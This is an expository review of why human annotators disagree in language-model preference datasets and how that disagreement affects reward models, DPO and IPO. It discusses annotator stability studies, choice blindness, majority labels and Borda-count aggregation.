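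Annotators can also disagree because a prompt is underspecified, which is not clearly a matter of taste or mistake. For example, a user who asks for a database server may want a description of one or a working imitation. Two annotators who guess differently are judging the responses against different requests, and they might agree if the user explained what he wanted.

### Taste or mistake?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and that standard training should not treat them as noise. They report that factors such as length, complexity and how people read a vague prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Xu and colleagues infer from this that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25%. Many of the examples support the view that most disagreements come from preferences, and they are stronger evidence than the percentages. It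 is hard to think of a mistake that would explain why two people prefer different nonsense poems about beans.

The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses, without asking the annotators for their reasons. To test this method, three of the researchers separately coded 50 more pairs from each dataset. Counting only identical sets of causes as agreement, their kappas were 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, which is usually considered moderate. With credit for partial overlap, they scored 0.68 and 0.62. Still, trained researchers who had agreed on a list of causes often disagreed about which ones applied. The samples are also small, and even with 100 coded pairs, the 14% for errors in MultiPref would have a margin of about 7 points either way.

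A larger problem is that the researchers coded only pairs on which people disagreed. Two language model responses nearly always differ somewhat in length or layout. If 40% of the undisputed pairs also showed a striking difference in length, finding one in 38% or 44% of the disputed pairs would be no evidence that length caused the dispute. The researchers could have tested this by coding a sample of undisputed pairs in the same way.

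A difference in style can also hide a mistake. If the long necklace response includes the false claim about tarnish, one annotator may notice it and pick the short response, while another misses it and picks the long one. Because the responses are 356 and 53 words long, a researcher might reasonably but wrongly attribute the disagreement to verbosity.

Even the category called "errors" covers false or broken content in the responses, not mistakes by annotators. Annotators may disagree about a pair with such content because one of them missed it, or because both saw it and only one thought it mattered. None of the ten causes covers slips such as skipping a paragraph or clicking the wrong button, which leave no trace in the responses. The figures of 14% and 24% could therefore be too high or too low as estimates of how often an annotator got something wrong.

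Other studies suggest a mixture of taste and mistakes. The strongest evidence for mistakes comes from the summary project. When its researchers judged pairs independently, they agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion shouldn't have removed so many disagreements if they came from fixed taste. People sometimes give in without being persuaded, and disagreements about summaries are easier to settle than disagreements about necklaces because anyone can check a summary against the original text. Still, the result suggests that people working alone miss things they would accept as important if a colleague pointed them out.

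Some disagreement comes from asking people to combine several qualities into one judgment. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators agreed 61.65% of the time when choosing the better response overall. When annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. People who differ only in how they weigh the two can still give the same answer on each. But annotators disagreed on about a third of the separate judgments.

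Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the pairs annotators disagree on also depend on how they are asked to judge them. Their students compared responses directly in one task and rated each response separately in another. The pairs with the largest disagreements were mostly different in the two tasks, and the correlation between the two sets of disagreements was only 0.2. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few examples are ambiguous under every way of asking. But each pair had only two annotators, so whether it looks disputed can depend on who judged it. This would lower the correlation even if some pairs were divisive in both tasks.

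Some evidence that disagreement reflects taste comes from LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two models. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied 10,794 comparisons on creative and everyday topics. Users picked a winner in 78.8% of them. Two other people read a sample of 50 and considered both responses acceptable in about 92% of cases. The researchers had already removed comparisons in which the user called both responses bad, which raises this figure. Still, it suggests that people comparing answers on such topics are usually choosing between two adequate ones, so picking either may not be a serious mistake.

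An individual annotator's choices also vary over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response in 68% of cases. Some of the disagreement between people may therefore not reflect a lasting difference between them.

Together, these results make it likely that taste plays a part in most disagreements about open-ended responses, but we can't estimate precisely from them how many also involve a mistake. Where annotators can check responses against a text, as with summaries, the share involving a mistake could be well above 25%.

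### Who disagrees with whom

If annotators disagreed only because of random slips, their disagreements would be unrelated to their backgrounds. Several datasets record these backgrounds, so researchers can look for a relationship.

MultiPref's developers gave each pair of responses to two ordinary crowdworkers and two people they had screened for expertise. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts gave different answers (the first response, the second or a tie) on 50.1% of the pairs. On 2,885 pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts' answer differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these pairs, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

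The 9.2% can't all be attributed to expertise, because two pairs of annotators from the same group would sometimes take opposite sides as well. Isolating the effect of expertise would require comparing this figure with the result of dividing the same four people at random. The models' win rates are more direct evidence that the groups differ. They changed by up to 2.8 percentage points when Jha switched from experts to crowdworkers. These shifts were too small to change the ranking of the six models, but he estimates that a change of group would alter the order of a ten-model ranking 86% of the time.

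Differences in culture and values have received more attention. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models in late 2023 and rate their answers. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Even the model that US participants chose most often had only a 45% chance of being picked when it appeared beside three others.

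People also wrote their own prompts, so part of the regional difference could come from what they asked. The researchers reduced this problem by balancing the types of conversation. They also found groups of people who had asked nearly identical questions, such as seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists. Differences in ratings remained. But as Jha points out, no two PRISM participants judged the same item, so the dataset can't show how often people from different backgrounds would disagree about the same two responses. Some of the regional changes may also be due to chance, since the researchers found that rankings based on 100 people were very noisy.

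In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by showing each person responses to 20 prompts drawn at random from a fixed set of 60 everyday ones. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For most prompts, they prepared responses that expressed opposing values, along with a balanced one. For example, the reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" might offer comfort that appeals to faith or secular advice about giving healing time. In all five countries, the average person was close to the balanced position, but many people leaned clearly towards each of the opposing values. Two people from the same country could therefore disagree as much as two people from different ones.

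Countries still differ. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to guess which of five countries a person came from, using their answers to a large international survey of values. It was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Values can vary widely within each country despite this result, because many small average differences can together identify a country even when no single answer does. But the survey asked about values in general, so it doesn't show how these people would choose between two chatbot responses. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that existing preference data is limited. More than 65% of PRISM's participants were white, and over 40% came from the US or the UK.

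How much of this variation appears in a preference dataset depends on the responses people can choose from. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested 21 language models on the same kinds of prompts and found that their answers in English nearly always leaned towards secular values and self-expression. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four responses from one model included none that expressed traditional values or put security first. Two annotators who would disagree about a religious and a secular reply to a grieving person may agree about two secular ones. High agreement in such a dataset can therefore result from similar responses, even if the annotators have very different values.

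## Would the same annotator choose the same response again?

If a preference label reports which response an annotator preferred, she is the best person to check it, and the simplest check is to show her the same two responses again. Test-retest agreement is the share of repeated items that a person labels the same way both times. Few preference datasets contain enough repeats to measure it.

Suppose an annotator picks the short necklace reply on Monday and the long one on Thursday. The replies haven't changed, so something about her or the way she was asked must have. She may have skipped a paragraph, learned something about jewellery in between, or changed her mind. She may also have had no preference on Monday for the label to record. Behavioural scientists have studied this last possibility since the 1960s and developed two ideas about it.

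### Non-attitudes

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse analysed a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had tossed a coin. This result would occur if, for example, 30% of people had a fixed opinion and the rest answered at random.

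Answers given four years apart were generally no less alike than answers given two years apart, which suggests that people hadn't gradually changed their minds. On one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power, the answers fitted a mixture of fixed opinions and random replies almost perfectly. Researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

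Some later researchers blamed the questions, arguing that people had real opinions which the survey measured badly. Converse's partial answer was that people who had brought up an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers to the same questions about it. The wording therefore worked reasonably well for people who cared about the subject.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that preference datasets contain non-attitudes too. They accept that choosing between two actual responses is sometimes more direct than answering a question about abstract preferences, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They are more worried about unfamiliar or value-laden judgments. They also note that survey answers change dramatically when people can say "I don't know", which many annotation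 interfaces don't allow.

### Constructed preferences

The other idea is that people do form a preference, but only when somebody asks for one. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews experiments that led psychologists to this view. In one of them, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, people considered two bets:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, with a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
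- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, with a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5

Each bet is worth 9 chips on average, and people chose the two about equally often. But when they named the lowest price they would sell each bet for, they put a higher price on the bet with the large prize about 88% of the time. Even among people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the other one.

Careless answers would not all point in the same direction like this. Slovic's explanation is that people focus on different things when they answer the two questions. Someone setting a price starts from the amount they could win and lowers it, usually by too little, whereas someone choosing gives more weight to the chance of winning. Two economists, Grether and Plott, tried to discredit the finding by using better incentives and tighter controls, but they found the same reversals. Other researchers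 eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

Slovic also describes a problem about road safety that is closer to an annotator's task. When people chose between two programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in a value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. People seem to choose by the most important quality, but weigh qualities more evenly when they have to supply a number. An annotator might similarly pick the more accurate of two replies in a direct comparison, but give the clearer one a higher score when rating them separately. This may be one reason Dsouza and Kovatchev's students disagreed about different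 pairs in their two tasks.

Someone without an opinion may change her answer when nothing about the question has changed, whereas someone who constructs a preference may give the same answer every time, as long as the question and the interface stay the same. Perfect test-retest agreement therefore wouldn't show that the preference existed before the annotator saw the question. In practice these patterns overlap, because a person with conflicting considerations may answer according to whichever comes to mind, and a different one may come to mind next time.

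### A retest after three days

The most direct evidence about chatbot responses is a small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a study of whether assistants should use what they remember about a user. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

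| First judgment | Comparisons | Same response preferred again |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 29 | 17 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 46 | 34 (73.9%) |
| All | 75 | 51 (68.0%) |

The lower figure for slight preferences makes sense, but the sample is too small to establish that the rate is really lower. With 29 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from about 41% to 75%, and chance could easily produce a 15-point gap between the two groups. The uncertainty is larger than this range implies, because the 75 comparisons came from only ten people, and one erratic person could affect several of them.

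The remaining 32% included ties as well as reversals, since a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat the choice. The option to declare a tie also lowers the repeat rate expected from guessing. In the main data, 18% of judgments were ties. Someone who gave ties at that rate and otherwise picked at random would repeat an earlier choice 41% of the time, rather than the 50% expected without ties.

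Other projects might find more or less stability. These participants judged answers to their own questions, so they knew what they had wanted, which most annotators have to guess. Some may also have remembered their first choice. Both would raise agreement. But people's tastes may be unusually unsettled on whether an assistant should bring up personal details, which would lower it. Because of the instability, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on pairs with a strong preference.

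*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) used more repetition, asking participants to choose between patients in a triage task in ten sessions over two weeks. Participants were less consistent on comparisons they found difficult, and their consistency was also related to response time. Models trained on the same people's answers from different sessions made significantly different predictions. The lower consistency on difficult comparisons fits the lower retest figure for slight preferences, although choosing who receives medical care is a more serious decision than choosing between two chatbot replies.

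*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in five sessions up to three days apart. It had 1,227 participants after excluding anyone who failed an attention check. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session. This design would also be useful for studying chatbot responses, because lapses of attention should affect repeats within a session about as much as repeats on different days, whereas a change of mind over several days would appear only between sessions.

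### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for existing repeats in two datasets. In PRISM, participants rated language models' answers during their own conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find similar items rated by the same person, requiring a closer match in PRISM than in PluriHarms, and counted a gap of at least 15 points between ratings as inconsistent.

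By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. Some of the gaps in PluriHarms may be justified, because 392 of the 673 pairs combined requests that the researchers expected to receive different scores. The PRISM figure rose to 55% in a robustness check that kept the same similarity threshold but used a much wider pool of 43,933 pairs. Because the result depends so heavily on which items count as repeats, neither number is a dependable estimate of how often people change their ratings.

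In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt, the response and the model were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by what they thought had gone wrong.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | One annotator gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 |
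| Measurement artefact | 4 | A response that merely repeated the prompt received 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a statement about people who lead insurrections received 63 and 85 |

The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the 44 cases, but that isn't the rate across all annotations, because the sample includes only cases where the scores differed by 15 points or more. An annotator who gave a greeting 80 both times would not appear in it.

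The researchers also assigned the categories by reading the content, without asking the annotators what they had been thinking. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in the first category because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. But PRISM participants often saw answers from several models together, so an annotator might have scored a plain greeting low beside a warmer one and high beside a ruder one. Her scores would then vary widely even if she ranked the greetings in the same order every time.

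A preference label records which of two responses an annotator prefers, but Ghafouri and colleagues analysed only individual scores, which also change when an annotator becomes more generous over an afternoon. Their results therefore show that individual ratings can be unstable, but not how often the same people would reverse a choice between two responses.

PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so the researchers compared scores for three pairs of differently worded requests that they considered equivalent. Annotators rated both requests in a pair 281 times, and in 16.7% of those cases their two scores differed by more than 30 points. The share of annotators whose scores differed that much was 5% for two harmless questions about executives at the bank Goldman Sachs and 24% for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person scored the two reactor requests 100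 and 0.

The reactor requests also differed by 15 points on average, so the wording pushed people in the same direction, as the theory of constructed preferences predicts. But one request was for a rapid increase in reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the other was for ways to maximise power output. A careful reader could see the first as sabotage and the second as reckless engineering. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some of the gaps may be reasonable responses to real differences between them.

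Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, they took each annotator's scores for all the requests on one theme, such as privacy, and divided the variation in those scores by the variation in randomly chosen sets of the same annotator's scores. A high ratio meant that someone's scores varied a lot within themes, not that they had changed their answer to a repeated question. Requests about privacy can range from harmless to dangerous, so an attentive annotator might have good reason to vary her scores.

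The researchers then simulated a small project by drawing five annotators at a time and taking a majority vote on whether each request was harmful. They compared votes drawn from all the annotators with votes drawn from the half with the lower ratios. Their detailed results list 17 reversed verdicts when they kept only this half, and 11 when they kept only the other. Some reversals are likely whenever the group of annotators changes, so it would have been useful to also test a random half.

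There is better evidence that the two halves differ systematically. Annotators with low ratios rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average, so removing the other half would make the verdicts stricter but not necessarily more accurate. Most annotators' ratings also varied less within themes than within random groups, which suggests that the ratings had a good deal of structure even if individual scores were sometimes erratic.

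### The swapped-choice experiment

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators would notice if someone changed their choice. The method comes from earlier experiments on "choice blindness", in which people picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. Those participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of trials.

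Wu recruited 50 people online and had each compare 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data. After some of the choices, Wu showed participants one response on a new page, told them they had selected it as the better one, and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per person, this was the response they had rejected. It had no A or B label, and the other response was no longer visible.

The 50 participants failed to report 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of them reported none. One participant compared two answers to the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one about the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant saw the rejected answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and praised its "specific and accurate information".

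That example is less typical than the 91% suggests. Language models sorted the written justifications by content, with a manual check:

| Content of the justification | Share of 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Says that this was not the chosen response | 9.0% |
| Matches the response originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Matches the substituted response | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either | 35.5% |

In about a third of the trials, people gave reasons that fitted their real choice while looking at the wrong text. Some may have remembered what they liked without noticing the swap, and others may have noticed but said nothing. Nine participants who had reported none of their swaps later described the manipulation in a questionnaire.

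Failing to notice a swap doesn't prove that the original choice was unstable. Wu didn't ask participants to choose again, and leaves test-retest stability to future work. Someone could pick the Venus answer ten times and still miss a substitution a second later, particularly if she trusted the website and wanted to finish the task. The two responses may also have been close in quality, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

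Wu argues that it makes no difference to training whether annotators miss a swap or notice it and say nothing, because the stored label is wrong either way. But ordinary annotation software stores the choice when the annotator makes it and wouldn't normally swap it afterwards. Wu's separate experiment with deliberately corrupted labels concerns reward models, not annotators. The finding matters more for projects that ask annotators to explain or confirm their choices. If people can write a sensible explanation for choosing a response they actually rejected, then such an explanation is weak evidence that the label is right.

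Wu also cites earlier research that bears more directly on whether people construct their preferences. When researchers misled people about which face they had preferred, this influenced their later choices, which suggests that telling people they prefer something can help create that preference.

### Inattention and weak preferences

Inattention is a simpler explanation for much of this instability. The person who gave 47 points to a response that only repeated the prompt probably hadn't read it. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency remains among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with the type of content and the wording, so inattention probably doesn't explain all of it. But passing a few checks shows only that someone was reading at those moments, and people may skim more when the text is technical or dull, so inattention could also vary with content.

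The distinction affects how to interpret a changed label. If the annotator skipped a paragraph on Monday, her first label was a mistake even as a record of her own taste, and the second is a better record. If she read both replies carefully each time, neither label is clearly a mistake.

Another reply is that an unsteady preference can still be real. Suppose an annotator, asked many times, would pick the short necklace reply three times in four. The Bradley-Terry model can represent this weak preference as a lead of about 1.1 points. Two independent choices by her would match only 62.5% of the time, because she has a 0.75 × 0.75 chance of picking the short reply twice and a 0.25 × 0.25 chance of picking the long one twice. On this view, the retest figures are roughly what one should expect. Ignoring ties, people would match their earlier choices 58.6% of the time if they favoured one response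 71% of the time, and 73.9% of the time if they favoured it 85% of the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such preferences can be defensible. But they object that the same model treats two other cases the same way, one where the annotator has no preference and one where her choice depends on something the model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the responses.

Choosing by habit seems more harmful for comparisons than choosing at random. If people without a preference choose at random, each response wins about half the time, and equal scores describe that correctly. Their labels waste money and make other people's preferences look weaker, but they don't favour a particular kind of response. A habit of choosing whichever response sounds more confident does favour one kind, and more labels from people with that habit would only reinforce the bias. Developers can cancel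 out the effect of position by randomising which response appears first, but they can't do this for a quality of the response itself, such as how confident it sounds.

Asking annotators the same question twice isn't enough to distinguish weak preferences from absent ones. Suppose 36% of annotators have a fixed preference and the other 64% toss a coin. On average, this group will repeat its choices 68% of the time, and so will a group in which everyone chooses one response 80% of the time. Over ten sessions, about 36% of the first group would make the same choice every time, compared with 11% of the second. Inconsistent choices can also look like differences between people. Two annotators with the same 80% preference would disagree 32% of the time, and you can't tell from one label each whether their tastes differ.

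A basic retest would not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, five annotators label 2,000 items each at 50 cents per label, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Each annotator would then have 100 repeats, enough to estimate a test-retest agreement of 70% to within about 9 percentage points.

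Showing annotators the same pair twice would catch people who click at random, but not people who consistently answer a different question from the one the developer had in mind. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may always take it to mean comforting. Each could make the same choice every time they saw a pair, while consistently disagreeing with the other.

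## What does a reward model learn from labels that disagree?

Two annotators with different tastes may each choose consistently, but their labels go into the same dataset, and the reward model gives each response only one score. What the model learns from opposing labels depends heavily on how many of them the developer keeps.

### The best score gap for a divided vote

Suppose 100 people compare the short necklace reply (A) with the long one (B), and 70 of them prefer A. The vote share of A, meaning the fraction of this group that prefers it, is 70%. If the dataset keeps all 100 votes and d is the score gap r(A) − r(B), the average loss is

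L(d) = −0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log σ(−d)

Each vote for A widens the gap d with a force of 1 − σ(d), the probability the model gave to B. Each vote for B narrows it with a force of σ(d). When 70% of the votes are for A, the forces balance at 0.7 × (1 − σ(d)) = 0.3 × σ(d), which gives σ(d) = 0.7. The model then predicts exactly the vote share, and the best gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

| Score gap | Predicted chance of choosing A | Average loss, all 100 votes kept | Loss, one label for A |
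|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.611 | 0.357 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.949 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 3.000 | 0.00005 |

If we keep all the votes, a reward gap of 3 in favor of A gives a higher loss than no gap at all, because the 30 votes for B heavily penalize overconfidence in A. The loss is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities match the split in the votes. This holds whether the 30 people who chose B had different tastes or clicked carelessly.

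Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove the general version in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They split the Bradley-Terry loss into two parts. The first is a constant that depends only on how divided the choices are (0.611 in this example). The second measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the actual ones, averaged over pairs according to how often the dataset compares them. Training can reduce only the second part, which reaches zero if some set of scores reproduces every vote share.

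### Majority labels

Now suppose the developer reduces the 100 votes to a majority label, the most common choice. The dataset then records only that A won, so the loss is −log σ(d) (last column of the table) whether the vote was 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. This loss keeps falling as the gap d grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

In practice, reward gaps stay finite, partly because the model uses the same parameters for many pairs. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses this case for logistic regression, assuming that several annotators label each example and that all judge by the same underlying weights, with independent random variation. A model trained on every label recovers those weights. A model trained on majority labels has weights that point in the right direction, so it tends to favour the right answers, but they are too large by a factor that grows roughly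 with the square root of the number of annotators.

Majority labels inflate the score gap because the model learns how likely a panel majority is to choose A, which is higher than the chance that one person will when most people prefer A. If 70% of the public prefers A, a majority of a random panel of five will choose A 84% of the time, and a majority of a panel of 25 will do so 98% of the time. These probabilities correspond to score gaps of about 1.6 and 4.0, compared with 0.85 for the original 70%. Hiring more annotators therefore makes the majority label more likely to identify the response most people prefer, but a worse guide to how many people prefer it.

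Cheng and colleagues also tested their predictions on two real datasets and one partly simulated one. Models trained on majority labels gave less accurate probabilities and made more classification errors than models trained on every label. But when the assumed model of the annotators is wrong, adding annotators keeps improving the direction of the weights learned from majority labels, while the gains level off for weights learned from every label. The assumption that all annotators share the same weights is doubtful for preferences, so the square-root rule is better read as an illustration than as a prediction about reward models.

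### One label per pair

Many preference datasets have only one annotator for each pair, so they can't record disagreement about a pair. The loss for such a pair is again −log σ(d), even if 30% of people would have chosen the other response.

A model can recover vote shares from such data only by generalising across similar pairs. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, each with a short and a long reply to a different question, and one annotator per pair, and the short reply wins 700 times. If the model can tell the replies apart only by length, it has to give every pair the same gap, and the best gap is again 0.85. A model with enough parameters to memorise the pairs can instead give each pair its own large gap in favour of the reply its annotator chose, which reduces the loss almost to zero but makes the model predict near-certainty for every pair.

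Even the model that generalises has learned the vote share of a group of pairs, which may differ from the vote share of every pair in it. The short reply would also win 700 times if everyone preferred it on 700 of the questions and the long reply on the other 300. If the wording of the questions distinguishes the two kinds, the model may learn to separate them, but it needs enough similar examples of each.

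Reward models also generalise less well when their training pairs differ from those they later score. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on general-purpose comparisons, treating a stronger reward model's choices as correct. The model trained on pairs from the same source as the test matched 82% of those choices. Two models trained on data that emphasises safety matched 74% and 75%.

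### Effects on DPO and IPO

The missing votes affect DPO more directly. In DPO, the score gap is the penalty strength β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of response A against response B. If the best gap is infinite, the ideal language model gives B a probability of zero, however large β is.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this can happen even when the public is divided. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose A about half the time, and a single annotator's label can't show any disagreement. The dataset then implies complete agreement, and β no longer restrains the model.

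Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove an extreme version of this result in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. If no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each response, every minimum of the DPO loss has an infinite reward gap between the two responses in every pair. This holds for any β, which affects only how quickly the gap grows during training.

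The loss also depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, so the chosen response can become less likely too. If the probability of the goldfish poem about memory falls a thousandfold while the ocean poem's falls to zero, the loss for that pair still approaches its minimum, and the lost probability goes to poems that nobody has compared. Real language models share parameters between responses, so the proof doesn't describe them exactly. But Fisch and colleagues argue that the proof is closer to practice than it looks, since datasets have one or a few labels per pair and the models have billions of parameters.

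Classic RLHF is less exposed to this problem because its reward models usually fit the labels imperfectly. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that developers regularise reward models, which keeps the scores moderate even when fitting the labels exactly would require infinite gaps between them. The penalty for moving away from the starting model can then keep the trained model close to it. DPO skips the reward model and so loses this protection.

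Their own method, identity preference optimization (IPO), gives the language model a finite target. Let h be the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one, and let τ play the role of β. For each label, IPO minimises

(h − 1/(2τ))²

If a pair has a single label, and it favours A, the best value of h is 1/(2τ). If a pair has many votes and 70% favour A, the best value falls to 0.4/(2τ), because the votes for B pull h towards −1/(2τ). The table shows how much each method would ideally multiply the odds of A against B, taking one pair on its own.

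| Method and penalty strength | 70% of many votes for A | One label for A, or a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 1 | 2.3 times | no limit |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | about 4,800 times | no limit |
| IPO, τ = 1 | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 7.4 times | 148 times |

IPO therefore limits the effect of a missing vote but can't supply it. A single label still has the same effect as a unanimous vote, and the model can still learn that people disagree only from similar pairs. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the difference between the methods on small problems with three or four possible responses, and left tests on language models to later work. Fisch and colleagues instead bring back the reward model and train the language model to match the gaps between the reward model's scores. In their experiments, this did about as well as earlier methods on unbiased preference data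 and better than both DPO and IPO on biased data.

### Reward models tested on divided pairs

If a developer keeps every vote, a reward model should in theory score two responses close together when annotators are divided and far apart when they agree. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For each dataset, they trained one Bradley-Terry model on majority labels and another on all the individual annotations, both starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They measured the average probability each model gave to the response it scored higher in held-out pairs.

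| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all annotations | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed: nobody opposed the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Tied: most annotators called a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverging | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Strongly diverging: significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

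On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was slightly more confident about diverging pairs than about agreed ones. It was too confident about the diverging pairs, since four annotators who disagree can split three to one at most. Training on all the annotations lowered average confidence on diverging pairs to 66.3%, which is plausible for a split vote, but confidence on agreed pairs fell almost as far, to 66.9%. The model had learned roughly how often people disagree overall, but not which pairs they disagree about. On HelpSteer2, keeping all the annotations made less difference, and average confidence on agreed and diverging pairs differed by only 4 points.

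Chance could explain part of this. Even if opinion were divided to the same degree on every pair, some panels of four would be unanimous and others would split, and no model could predict which. But another result suggests that the text contains some information about where people will disagree. Zhang and colleagues also trained models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of one number. They measured how often each model rated a strongly diverging pair as more divided than another pair, where guessing gives 50%. On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry models did this 46% of the time with majority labels and 44% with all the annotations, while the best model with score ranges did it 61.5% of the time. That model was about as accurate as the others at picking the preferred response. Still, 61.5% is only modestly better than guessing, so much of the disagreement remained unpredictable.

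One likely reason for the Bradley-Terry models' failure is that a single gap in reward can't distinguish indifference from strong disagreement. Annotators may split evenly because they don't care which response wins, or because half strongly prefer one response and half the other, and the correct gap is zero in both cases. But responses that differ sharply in length or in willingness to help often provoke strong preferences on both sides, and a model that has learned which side usually wins will tend to give such pairs a large gap.

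Replacing the reward model with a language model that judges pairs doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues let one such judge declare a tie, but it still picked a winner for 73.8% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref, compared with 73.1% of the agreed ones. The difference was larger on HelpSteer2, where it picked a winner for 57.3% of diverging pairs and 64.6% of agreed ones. AI feedback from a judge like this would give confident labels to many diverging pairs.

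### The Borda count

A reward model has to rank many responses using comparisons from people with lasting differences in preference. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that it learns to rank them by Borda count, which is a response's average chance of being preferred to an alternative drawn from the dataset. The term comes from a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and gives them points according to their positions.

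As before, a response's score stops moving when the number of wins the model predicts for that response equals the number it actually gets, here counted across comparisons with many other responses. Predicted wins rise with the score, so a response that wins more often on average ends up with a higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from all the responses, scores that can take any value, and a small penalty on large scores to keep them finite.

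The Borda count measures how often people prefer a response, not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gives college admissions advice, mostly to students from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose reading about it leaves 80% of users 1 point worse off and the other 20% 20 points better off. Mentioning the grant benefits users by 3.2 points on average, but the response that mentions it loses 80% of its comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

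Even in a divided population, the Borda count generally produces the same ranking as the average if people's scores vary around the average in the same way for every response. Giving strong preferences less weight isn't always a fault, since Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But their results mean that a developer who trains on pooled comparisons has chosen a voting rule, probably without intending to. Under this rule, annotators can sometimes gain influence by misreporting what they prefer.

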